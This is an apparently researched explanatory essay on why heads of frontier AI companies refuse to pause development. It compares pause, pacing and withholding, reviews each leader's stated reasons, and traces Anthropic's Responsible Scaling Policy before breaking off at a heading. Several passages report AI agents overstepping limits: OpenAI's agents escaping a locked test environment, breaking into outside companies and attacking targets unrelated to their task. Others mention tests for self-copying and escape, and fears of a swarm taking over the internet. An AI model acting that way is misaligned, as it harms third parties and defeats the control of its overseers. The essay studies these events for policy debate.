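# Why the heads of leading AI companies say they will not pause

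## What does it mean for an AI company to pause?

Frontier AI companies train AI models that are among the most capable yet built. Several of their leaders say publicly that the technology could do great damage or slip out of human control, and they continue to build it. Since 2023, campaigners, scientists and some of the companies' own employees have asked them to stop or slow down. The leaders have mostly declined to stop, usually arguing that a halt would only help rivals who are less careful or who would break a promise to stop. Whether that is a good answer depends partly on what kind of pause they are refusing, because people use the word for several different things.

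### The companies and their leaders

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and went public in November 2026. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both companies do little besides AI, so each man runs the whole business that builds the technology he warns about.

Google is more complicated. Demis Hassabis was chief executive of its AI division, Google DeepMind, until August 2026, when he became the division's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the division as a senior vice president under Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) noted that Kavukcuoglu does not have the title of chief executive. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, the messages that Pichai and Hassabis sent to staff on the day of the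 change, Hassabis wrote that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as able as people across most intellectual work, felt close, and that it was critical to get the next steps right. But Pichai wrote that Google had "to continue to move fast".

Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI early in 2026. The unit became SpaceXAI in July (Moon 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, after President Trump ordered a switch to the term "super intelligence", Musk said it would become SpaceXSI but set no date (Constantin 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*). "xAI" remains the most convenient name.

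At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and Alexandr Wang is chief AI officer. Wang warned in November 2026 that humanity may lose control of superintelligence, the field's term for AI well beyond human ability (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). Satya Nadella heads Microsoft, and Mustafa Suleyman heads its AI division. *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026) reports Nadella's public position that advanced AI must stay under human control and that more people should have access to it. When Kavukcuoglu, Wang or Suleyman talks about stopping, the order would have to come from the person he answers to, who also has other businesses to run.

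### What stops and what carries on

A company makes a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict vast amounts of text and other data. Further training then shapes how it behaves, staff test it, and the company puts it on sale. A pause is a temporary stop to training more capable models. It need not affect the models that customers already use. In late 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, and Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not change the availability of its current ones.

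Withholding a finished model is different from pausing. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. A company can still use an unreleased model for its own research, thieves can try to steal it, and the company can start training its successor the next day. In November 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) included "pausing model launches" in a list of voluntary measures, using "pausing" to mean withholding.

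Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The word spread in 2026, helped by a July petition called "Pacing the Frontier" that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed. In September, Amodei (2026) used it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to describe his own plan, which he said did not mean halting training or technical progress. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. Daniel Eth, quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000.

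One of Anthropic's pacing measures directly concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. AI progress continues under this rule, but the wait delays one of the processes that drive it.

### Alone, together, or on condition

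A unilateral pause is a pause by one company whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's delay is the clearest example. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he explained that Anthropic wanted better security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy) and better alignment, meaning a model that more reliably does what its makers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI's pause in the summer was less voluntary. Its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, and Altman said the breach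 forced OpenAI to pause model training.

So two of the six companies have already paused, briefly and alone. Yet in the essay announcing the delay, Amodei also says that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". This is consistent only if "pausing" there means something larger than six weeks at one firm, presumably a halt of uncertain length or a halt to AI development in general. The leaders refuse that larger kind of pause. When one of them calls a pause impossible, he could mean a stop by his own company or a stop by everybody, and the difference matters because a company plainly can put off its own training run.

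A joint pause is one that several companies or countries agree to make together. The best-known example, the open letter of March 2023, was only a proposal. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) describes a later proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. Work resumes when the danger has been investigated and the models meet safety thresholds fixed in advance. Unlike a calendar pause, this one starts and ends based on test results.

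In a conditional offer, a company says it would pause if named others verifiably did so too. Anthropic made one in June 2026, in an essay from its research arm, the Anthropic Institute. In the passage that Felstead quotes, the company said it expected to slow its work, or halt it for a time, if the other leading developers did the same and this could be verified. Such an offer requires nothing of the company until the others act. It is also a weaker commitment than signing an agreement, and its wording ("we expect that we would") leaves the company some room not to pause even if the others do.

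### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute is a campaigning organisation that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

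The institute wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", with outside experts auditing compliance. At the same time, developers were to help governments set up AI regulators, a system for tracking large pools of computing power, rules on liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. The institute also cited a recent OpenAI statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and that the most advanced efforts should agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use. The institute agreed and said that this point had already arrived.

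The pause requested in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter was narrower than much of the later argument about it suggests. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter's date, explains that the institute was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on the use of systems already on the market. The letter's notes list several precedents for restraint: human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter organisms such as viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous.

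By 29 March more than 1,100 people had signed, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Fortune (2023) reported that day that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. The historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, whose institute, Mila, confirmed it in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The letter now has 31,810 signatures. Musk's is awkward because he now runs one of the companies that such a pause would bind.

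No company stopped during the six months, and no government imposed a moratorium. One explanation, from Felstead, is that no laboratory could be confident the others would follow. This is a version of the leaders' own argument.

### Seven reasons for refusing

A leader who declines to pause can appeal to at least seven kinds of reason.

1. A domestic rival would continue: if one American company stops, another takes its place at the front, and the dangerous models arrive anyway.
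2. A foreign rival would continue: the lead would pass to companies abroad, above all in China, and perhaps to an authoritarian government.
3. Nobody can check compliance: a company that kept its word would have no way to tell whether the others were still training in secret.
4. The law forbids agreement: competitors who jointly decide to hold back their products may break antitrust law, which in the United States prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade".
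5. It would cost too much money: the company would lose sales and investors while its debts and its bills for computing power kept falling due.
6. Benefits would be lost: medical treatments and other advances that AI might bring would come later, and some people would die waiting.
7. The time gained would have no use: researchers would not know what to do with the extra months that would make the next model any safer.

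Most of these appear in Amodei's two essays. He writes about authoritarian powers, coordination that is "legally challenging" without government support, and the difficulty of verifying compliance. The lost benefits are personal for him, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He has changed his mind about how useful the extra time would be. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because people could not have learned much about the dangers of strong models by studying the weak ones of that period, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

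Other people cite money as a reason more readily than the company heads do. The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026) says the two leading companies are driven by competition and a need to pay off debts and justify valuations. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) says roughly 40% of the American stock market rests on the expectation that AI will be profitable. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta's chief financial officer warned that failure of the company's AI effort would be "very, very bad in financial terms". The warning was about failing at AI, but a finance department might see a long pause in much the same way.

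Some of the seven reasons count only against pausing alone, some only against a joint pause, and some against both. The objection that a rival would continue, at home or abroad, is a reason not to stop alone, and it loses its force if the rival stops too. Compliance and antitrust law are obstacles only to a joint pause, because a company that stops alone has no partner to monitor and has made no agreement that a court could strike down. Cost, lost benefits and the the concern that the time gained would be useless count against both kinds, although the cost to each company should be smaller if its competitors also pause. A leader who mentions only rivals has therefore given no reason against a joint pause. If rivals are his only objection, he should be willing to offer to pause if they do.

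### Stated and operative reasons

All seven are possible stated reasons, meaning reasons a leader gives in public. An operative reason determines what the company does, so removing it would change the decision. Suppose a leader says his company cannot stop because a Chinese competitor would carry on, and then the competitor does stop and inspectors confirm it. The reason was operative if his company then stops too, but not if it keeps training and he switches to another reason, such as cures for cancer.

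He need not have lied. A person can sincerely believe that a Chinese lead would be a disaster and still run a company that would keep training without that danger, because its investors expect it to. A leader may therefore be honest about what he believes but wrong about why his company keeps training. If fear of rivals and fear of bankruptcy would each be enough to keep a company going, removing only one would change nothing, so neither alone determines whether it continues. Someone who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the company had no reason to continue.

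Jeff Dean was Google's chief scientist until August 2026, when he left to start a new company. He said that working outside a public company gave his team room for decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. He was not talking about a pause, but his remark implies that financial interest weighs on decisions inside a public company even when nobody mentions it. Critics also question Anthropic's stated reasons for warning about AI's dangers. Amodei notes that they accuse it of hype and of regulatory capture, meaning an attempt to shape the rules to its own advantage.

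Sometimes a leader says outright which reason the decision to continue depends on. In his November essay Amodei gave three grounds against stopping: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He added that if Anthropic ever stopped believing the last of these, "we would stop", and he attached no condition about rivals. Taken literally, that is a promise to pause unilaterally, and it means that whatever China does, Anthropic's decision to continue depends on its belief that AI can be built safely. Nobody outside the company can test the promise while Anthropic holds that belief. The six-week delay is easier to interpret. Anthropic undertook it without waiting for anyone to match it, so the fear that rivals would continue did not prevent a pause of that length. It remains unclear how much longer a pause would have to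 be before that fear did prevent it.

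## Why do the leaders say they cannot stop alone?

For more than three years before Anthropic's six-week delay, the heads of the frontier AI companies had explained why they would not pause. Their reasons are more varied than the usual summary, which is that rivals would carry on. The earliest replies came in the weeks after the Future of Life Institute published its letter in March 2023. Pichai said within days that rivals would carry on, Altman first raised other kinds of objections, and Amodei has given several answers that are hard to reconcile.

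### Pichai and Altman answer the letter

Kevin Roose, a host of the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, asked Pichai on 31 March 2023 whether Google might take part in a six-month pause. Pichai said it was not clear to him how anyone would do that. When Roose suggested that he could simply email his engineers and tell them to take a break, Pichai answered, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He then said there was no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*).

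Of the seven reasons, Pichai's is mainly the one about domestic rivals, with a hint of the one about compliance. He said that stopping would achieve nothing unless others stopped too, not that Google was unable to stop. He thought AI needed regulation but would not endorse a moratorium, so it is unclear whether he would have welcomed the government action he said a pause required. There is little sign that he has changed his mind since. In August 2026 he was still telling staff that Google had to move fast.

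Altman spoke by video link at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 April 2023. The researcher and interviewer Lex Fridman asked him about the letter, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*. Altman complained that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He agreed with parts of the letter's thrust, and said that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 after training it and before releasing it (Business Today, 2023).

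These objections are not about rivals. A month later, on 16 May, Altman told a Senate subcommittee under oath that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months (*Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*). So OpenAI already intended to do roughly what the letter's signatories wanted, at least with its main model, but Altman still would not promise it. He told the senators that the letter's framing was wrong. He preferred audits and safety standards that models would have to meet, and he was not sure what companies were supposed to do after the six months. He expected that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and need to pause, but he had not yet seen anything like that.

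Of the seven, the closest is the complaint that there would be no use for the time gained. A plan is easier to drop than a promise, and OpenAI may have wanted to keep that option because of its competitors, but Altman did not give that as his reason.

According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman instead wanted a new agency to license any effort above a certain level of capability, with the power to take the licence away. He also wanted independent experts to conduct audits, and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape. Senator Lindsey Graham suggested that no world body would get this right without doing something about China. Altman said only that some set of controls had to have global effect, and in that reply he did not cite China as a reason for OpenAI to press on. He had told another senator that international standards were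 workable because of America's power over the companies and the supply of chips.

Altman did give one reason for continuing that is not on the list of seven. He said companies should release systems while they are still weak so that people and institutions can learn to deal with them, because building something very powerful in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" would go badly. This is a reasonable argument for releasing models, but it has less to do with whether a company should train stronger ones, since people could keep learning from GPT-4 during a pause. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman said that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. His answer concerns his own motives, not those of the company's investors.

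Two weeks after the hearing, he signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fortune (2023) teased him for signing a 22-word statement after he had criticized the pause letter for lacking nuance.

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had run into the kind of problem he had told senators to expect. After its agents broke into outside systems, the company paused parts of its frontier development, even though its rivals had not agreed to pause theirs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

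In 2023 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank usually friendly to large technology companies, put the argument about China more bluntly, warning that China would race ahead and calling for America to speed up. Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist, objected that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that it would be terrible policy for them to halt technologies they did not understand. Fortune (2023) listed both objections the day before Pichai's interview came out. Like Pichai, Ng thought a pause would need governments, but he took this as a reason to reject the idea outright.

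### Hassabis asks who would have monitored it

Hassabis did not sign the letter either. His fullest explanation is in a long quotation that the user williamkiely posted on the forum LessWrong. It comes from chapter 18 of *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Hassabis said it directly to Mallaby, but in retrospect rather than as a reply in March 2023. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* describes extensive interviews between the two men.

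Hassabis told Mallaby that a six-month moratorium "doesn't help". He said that only the people who had signed the letter would have stopped, when "you need the whole world to pause, including China". He also asked who would have monitored it. His first two points, about domestic and foreign rivals, are objections to stopping alone, but the question about monitoring applies to a joint pause, which is what the letter had asked for. Hassabis doubted that anyone could deliver one.

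He also objected that a pause might make things worse. If chips and data centres kept improving during a ten-year moratorium, he said, then when it ended a gifted programmer in his parents' garage would have as much computing power as a data centre has now, and the race would be wilder than before. There are now only a few leading companies, and their heads all know one another, but after the moratorium everyone would depend on "random actors".

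This argument is serious against a long ban on training that leaves hardware alone, but poor against a six-month pause. If the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years but only about 19% in six months, which is far too little to bring a home setup close to a data centre. A weaker version of the worry does apply to short pauses, because other companies catch up while the leaders wait, and an agreement among ten companies is harder to reach than one among four.

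Mallaby thought Hassabis had a point, and saw indirect support for it in the fact that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, also refused to sign. But Yudkowsky refused because the letter asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down frontier development everywhere, by force if a country held out. He and Hassabis agreed that a voluntary pause by some companies would not work, but they drew opposite conclusions.

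Hassabis's later statements are consistent with that view, and less hostile to slowing down. In February 2025, at a summit in Paris where the United States and Britain declined to sign a joint communiqué, he told Axios (2025) that racing makes AI harder to keep safe and that rules only work when most nations agree to them. In January 2026, while discussing memory chip shortages with Semafor's technology editor, he said "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast" (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). Such a shortage avoids both of his objections to the letter, because it slows many companies at once and needs no monitoring. At Davos the same month, he was warmer about a joint pause than he had ever been about the letter.

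In July 2026 he proposed an answer to his own question about monitoring. Companies would give new models to a testing body, led by the United States and with a mostly independent board, 30 days before launch. If the tests uncovered major risks, the leading developers could coordinate a slowdown, Semafor reported. The rules would cover frontier models from any country, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), and once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The proposal moved Hassabis some way towards what the letter's signatories wanted, but not towards stopping alone.

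### Musk signs, then competes

Musk is the only one of these leaders who signed. He had worried about AI for years and had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in its early days. He had also responded to that worry before by starting a company. In 2015 DeepMind held a private meeting on AI oversight at his headquarters in California, partly hoping to keep him from becoming a rival. He attended, then founded OpenAI with Altman, explicitly as a counterweight to Google and DeepMind. According to williamkiely, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman had told Musk that Hassabis could not be trusted with artificial general intelligence.

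Musk did much the same in 2023, and the timing is awkward for him. He registered X.AI as a company in Nevada on 9 March, thirteen days before the date on the open letter. By 18 April he had announced a chatbot project called TruthGPT (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*). He told Fox News's Tucker Carlson that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because humans are an interesting part of it. When he presented xAI to the public in July, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so xAI would build it, he hoped in a good way. In June 2025 he told an audience of young founders that AI was coming whether he took part or not, and that he would rather take part than watch.

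Musk's reason is that rivals would continue, and he adds that his own AI would be safer than theirs. The registration in March shows that he was preparing to compete before he signed the call for a pause, so he did not simply join in reluctantly after the call failed. A six-month halt on training anything stronger than GPT-4 would also barely have held him back, because he had no such model, and it would have given him time to catch up. None of this proves that he signed in bad faith. The donation to the institute came long before xAI, and a person who expects a pause to fail may sensibly prepare for that. His fears and his commercial interest both gave him reason to sign, so the signature is weak evidence of either motive.

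### Meta and Microsoft

Microsoft declined to comment on the letter when Mollman asked. Mustafa Suleyman, now its AI chief, was running another company at the time. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape its makers' control. This is a promise to stop alone, but a narrow one, and its effect depends on who decides that a system is dangerous enough to stop.

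Meta did not join the heads of the other major companies in signing the extinction statement of May 2023. Its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, dismissed the danger, so the company had no need to justify continuing. In September 2025 Zuckerberg said on a podcast that it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars on AI, but that he saw a greater risk in being late. He was talking about investment, not a pause, but the heads of the other companies seldom give a commercial reason so openly. Wang's November 2026 warning about superintelligence is much closer to what Altman and Amodei have been saying since 2023.

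### Amodei says it is not possible

Amodei has explained himself at greater length than the others, and his explanation has changed the most. He did not sign the letter. In the same month, though, Anthropic wrote in its general views on AI safety that it might help direct collective effort into safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime" if making AI safe turned out to be close to impossible.

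Two years later he doubted that countries could manage even a slowdown. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, the council's president, Michael Froman, asked him about the prospects for talks with China on AI. Amodei supported such talks but did not expect much from them. He could imagine laws that restrained companies in the United States and allied democracies. But when two sides are racing to build something of such economic and military value, he said, "it's hard to imagine them slowing down significantly". He thought more cooperation might be possible if there were strong evidence that AI systems were about to act against human interests.

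Amodei also told Froman that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. He thought the decision had "real commercial consequences". He offered the story as proof of good character, which is fair, since the company gave up something valuable. The delay also illustrates the trouble with acting alone, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the race started anyway.

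The answer that critics quote most often comes from August 2025, when Amodei was a guest on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Collison asked whether the big risk was too much caution, since clumsy regulation might slow AI down and people would miss out on its benefits. Amodei agreed that this mattered, and mentioned deaths in his own family. But he said that some of the dangers could threaten civilisation, and that he did not want to take idle chances with those. Then, though Collison had not asked about a pause, Amodei said, perhaps to reassure him, that he was not at all an advocate of stopping or pausing, and that it was "just not possible".

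He gave two reasons. The first was that "we have geopolitical adversaries", who would make the technology regardless. The second was money. He began to say what happens if you propose even the slightest amount of something, presumably restraint, but broke off to say that he had done so himself and had "many trillions of dollars of capital" lined up against him.

The adversaries and the capital are separate obstacles, and removing one would leave the other. The adversaries are a reason to think that foreign countries would not stop, while the capital explains why American companies and politicians would resist a rule that made them stop. Neither shows that Anthropic itself cannot pause, so "not possible" makes sense only as a claim about the technology as a whole. Oddly, he also spoke as if all the capital were on the other side, though Anthropic had taken billions of dollars from Amazon and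 Google.

He wanted a small reduction in speed. If AI could make the economy grow by 10% a year, he suggested, perhaps the world could accept 9% and use the difference to "buy insurance against all of these risks". An economy growing at 9% takes about eleven years to reach the size that one growing at 10% reaches in ten. He was prepared to trade roughly a year of benefits per decade for safety, so the lost benefits were not a decisive reason for him against slowing down, despite the deaths in his family.

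In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping, "or even substantially slowing", is "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that, with enough data and computing power, it almost emerges by itself. If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast. Even if every company in the democratic world stopped, by agreement or because the law required it, he argues that authoritarian countries would keep going. He sees no way to persuade them otherwise, because the technology is so valuable and anyone could do so little to enforce a deal.

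This argument is more careful than the one on the podcast because it considers a single company and a group of companies separately. The argument about a single company depends on the words "nearly as fast". If they are true, Anthropic would achieve little by stopping, but the world would also lose little, since somebody else would soon supply the same medicines and economic growth. To conclude that Anthropic ought to continue, Amodei also needs the premise that things go better when Anthropic is among the builders.

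The second half of the argument limits how long democracies could safely stop, but it does not rule out stopping. Amodei proposed denying authoritarian countries advanced chips and the machines that make them, which would give democracies a lead they could "spend" on building more carefully. He put the lead at a few years at most, because after that the other countries would make their own chips. A lead of that length, if it exists, is long enough to cover a pause of a few months.

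Amodei wrote in this essay that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and that this was why even simple measures such as export controls had met so much resistance in Washington. He called this "the trap". Quartz objected that he was describing a gold rush he was helping to lead, and presenting Anthropic as "the only shop that's worrying out loud". The blogger Zvi was kinder in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, and found the essay entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before. Both could be right, because Amodei had complained about the power of AI money for some time but had never listed Anthropic's own need for it as a reason to continue.

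### Amodei revises his answer

Amodei's position changed considerably over the next eight months. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside testing and for a government power to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He accepted that harsher measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, but he did not want to go further than the evidence supported. In September he called for pacing.

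In the September essay, Amodei also wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023. He said the models of that time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, manipulation or hacking. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

This is the seventh reason, that the time gained would have no use, and Amodei gives it here without mentioning rivals. The claim is plausible for alignment research, but the letter had also called for safety protocols and regulators, and work on those can start without a model capable of deception. In his June essay, Amodei judged that the first government measures were at least a year behind the technology, which suggests that an earlier start would have been useful. But he also argued there that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so lawmakers would probably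 have written rules that missed the real dangers. That is a reason to expect less from six months of work, but hardly a reason to expect nothing, because building an agency that knows its subject takes a long time, whatever rules it ends up enforcing.

Amodei gave two causes for the shift from "fundamentally untenable" to "we must slow the pace" in eight months. First, recursive self-improvement had been making AI advance much faster since about the summer. Second, the agents that escaped at OpenAI had behaved like a fanatical collective, attacking targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of the same kind could take over much of the internet.

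Both are reasons for wanting to slow down more than before. In January, however, he had objected that slowing down substantially would not work, because authoritarian countries would continue and nobody could enforce a deal. Faster and more frightening progress does not remove that obstacle, and may make it worse, since countries have more to gain from a more powerful technology. The two positions are partly consistent. The January essay had already allowed a slight moderation that would use up some of the democracies' lead, and the September plan also begins with measures inside Anthropic, then in the democracies, and only afterwards seeks a deal with authoritarian states. He had also told Froman in 2025 that strong evidence of danger might make cooperation possible. But the simplest explanation is that "untenable" had been too strong, and that he had treated slowing down as impossible while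 he thought it would sacrifice too much, then looked for ways to do it when the danger grew.

### Why each company thinks it should be the one to continue

Other leaders share Amodei's premise that things go better when their own company is among the builders. Amodei told Collison on the podcast that he had started Anthropic because he doubted the people and motives at other companies, and thought that at least one developer with "a strong compass" would improve the rest. Altman defended OpenAI by pointing to the months it had spent on GPT-4. Hassabis, himself one of today's leaders, feared the "random actors" who might replace them. Musk thought that a truth-seeking AI would spare humanity. Pichai comes closest to being an exception, because in his reply to Roose he claimed only that a lone pause would fail, not that Google was more careful than anyone else.

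Up to a point these claims are compatible. The leading American companies could all be more careful than an unknown newcomer or a laboratory under an authoritarian government, but they cannot each be more careful than all the others. Several of them exist because their founders thought they would be. Musk helped to found OpenAI because he distrusted Google and DeepMind. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 because they felt its leaders did not take the dangers seriously enough, and Musk later set up xAI to compete with both. Each time, people who feared a careless race added another competitor to it. In the discussion under his LessWrong post, williamkiely argues that somebody would have founded companies like these anyway, perhaps a few years later. He is probably right that DeepMind would not have stayed alone for long. But a few years is about the lead that Amodei hopes to gain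 through export controls, and Amodei considers that lead well worth having.

Hassabis has raised an objection to this reasoning, although he aimed it at LeCun. LeCun was sure that a safe way to build AI existed and that Meta would use it. Even if LeCun built it correctly, Hassabis asked Mallaby, "what's to stop half the world building it the wrong way?" The same question applies to Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A careful company that stays in the race does not prevent a careless one from causing a disaster unless it can change how the careless one behaves.

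Hassabis and Amodei both believe that staying involved can give them influence over safety. Hassabis told Mallaby that he had once tried to bind Google with a safety charter and a governance board. He gave up, partly because people tend to put such limits in the wrong places when they set them years in advance, and decided that he would do more good by earning Google's trust and being part of the discussion when a safety question came up. Amodei points to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, and he told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies followed within months. That is a case of one company changing what its rivals do by staying in the business. But the policy they copied was voluntary, and Anthropic could rewrite it. Anthropic later withdrew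 the promise to pause that the policy had contained.

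## Why did Anthropic withdraw its promise to pause?

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in writing to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped the promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei and the board approved the new version unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of a TIME report. The official explanation largely repeated Amodei's argument from essays and interviews that a careful company which stops alone only helps careless ones. The people behind the change also had other reasons, some of which would apply even if Anthropic had no rivals.

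### How the 2023 promise worked

Anthropic (2023) modelled the first version loosely on the American government's biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. The company sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. Models at that level showed early signs of dangerous abilities but could not yet cause a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running on its own.

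Each level required its own safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect the weights so well that criminals were unlikely to steal them and even a state could do so only at significant expense. Before Anthropic released the model, outside experts had to try and fail to get help from it in causing a catastrophe. If the company could train a model at a given level but not yet meet that level's requirements, it committed to "pause the scaling" until it could.

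To decide when to pause, Anthropic planned to test a model every time its effective compute (the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. A model that fell just short of the warning at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be at only two-thirds of the dangerous level. If a test triggered the warning and the safeguards were not ready, training had to stop while staff worked out whether the danger was real. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had.

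This was a promise to pause unilaterally, with a fairly precise trigger and a financial pledge to support it, but Anthropic later loosened the terms. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that its tests in one area had not been designed to give the sixfold margin. It judged the added risk to be minimal. In version 2.0 of the policy, published the same day, it dropped the sixfold margin as a fixed requirement and allowed six months between tests instead of three. By May 2025 it had also dropped the financial pledge, and promised only to rehearse a pause and to warn internal stakeholders that one might come.

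### The exception for reckless rivals

The first version had a narrow escape clause. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. The company would act only in consultation with governments and make its case publicly as far as possible.

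Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic came close to rejecting the argument it would later adopt. In a footnote on how to measure a model's danger, it said the comparison should leave out other companies' language models, to avoid a race to the bottom. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, the company wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

In the second version the exception became much wider, no longer requiring a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. As worded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, it covers any developer that has passed, or is about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, if this poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", but it would have to acknowledge the overall danger,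 including the danger from its own models, and press the American government to act. Because Anthropic could lower its safeguards instead of pausing until it met them, from October 2024 its promise to pause depended on how rivals behaved. Few people seem to have noticed, perhaps because the new exception was also in a footnote.

Anthropic had to move up a level only once under these rules. In May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, at a cost it later described as reasonable, because it could no longer make a strong case that its models posed little biological risk. That month it also narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the weights. It argued that the threat at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a few employees capable of theft hardly changed it. That may be right, but the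 change shows that a company that writes its own standard can also adjust it when it has to meet it.

### What version 3.0 changed

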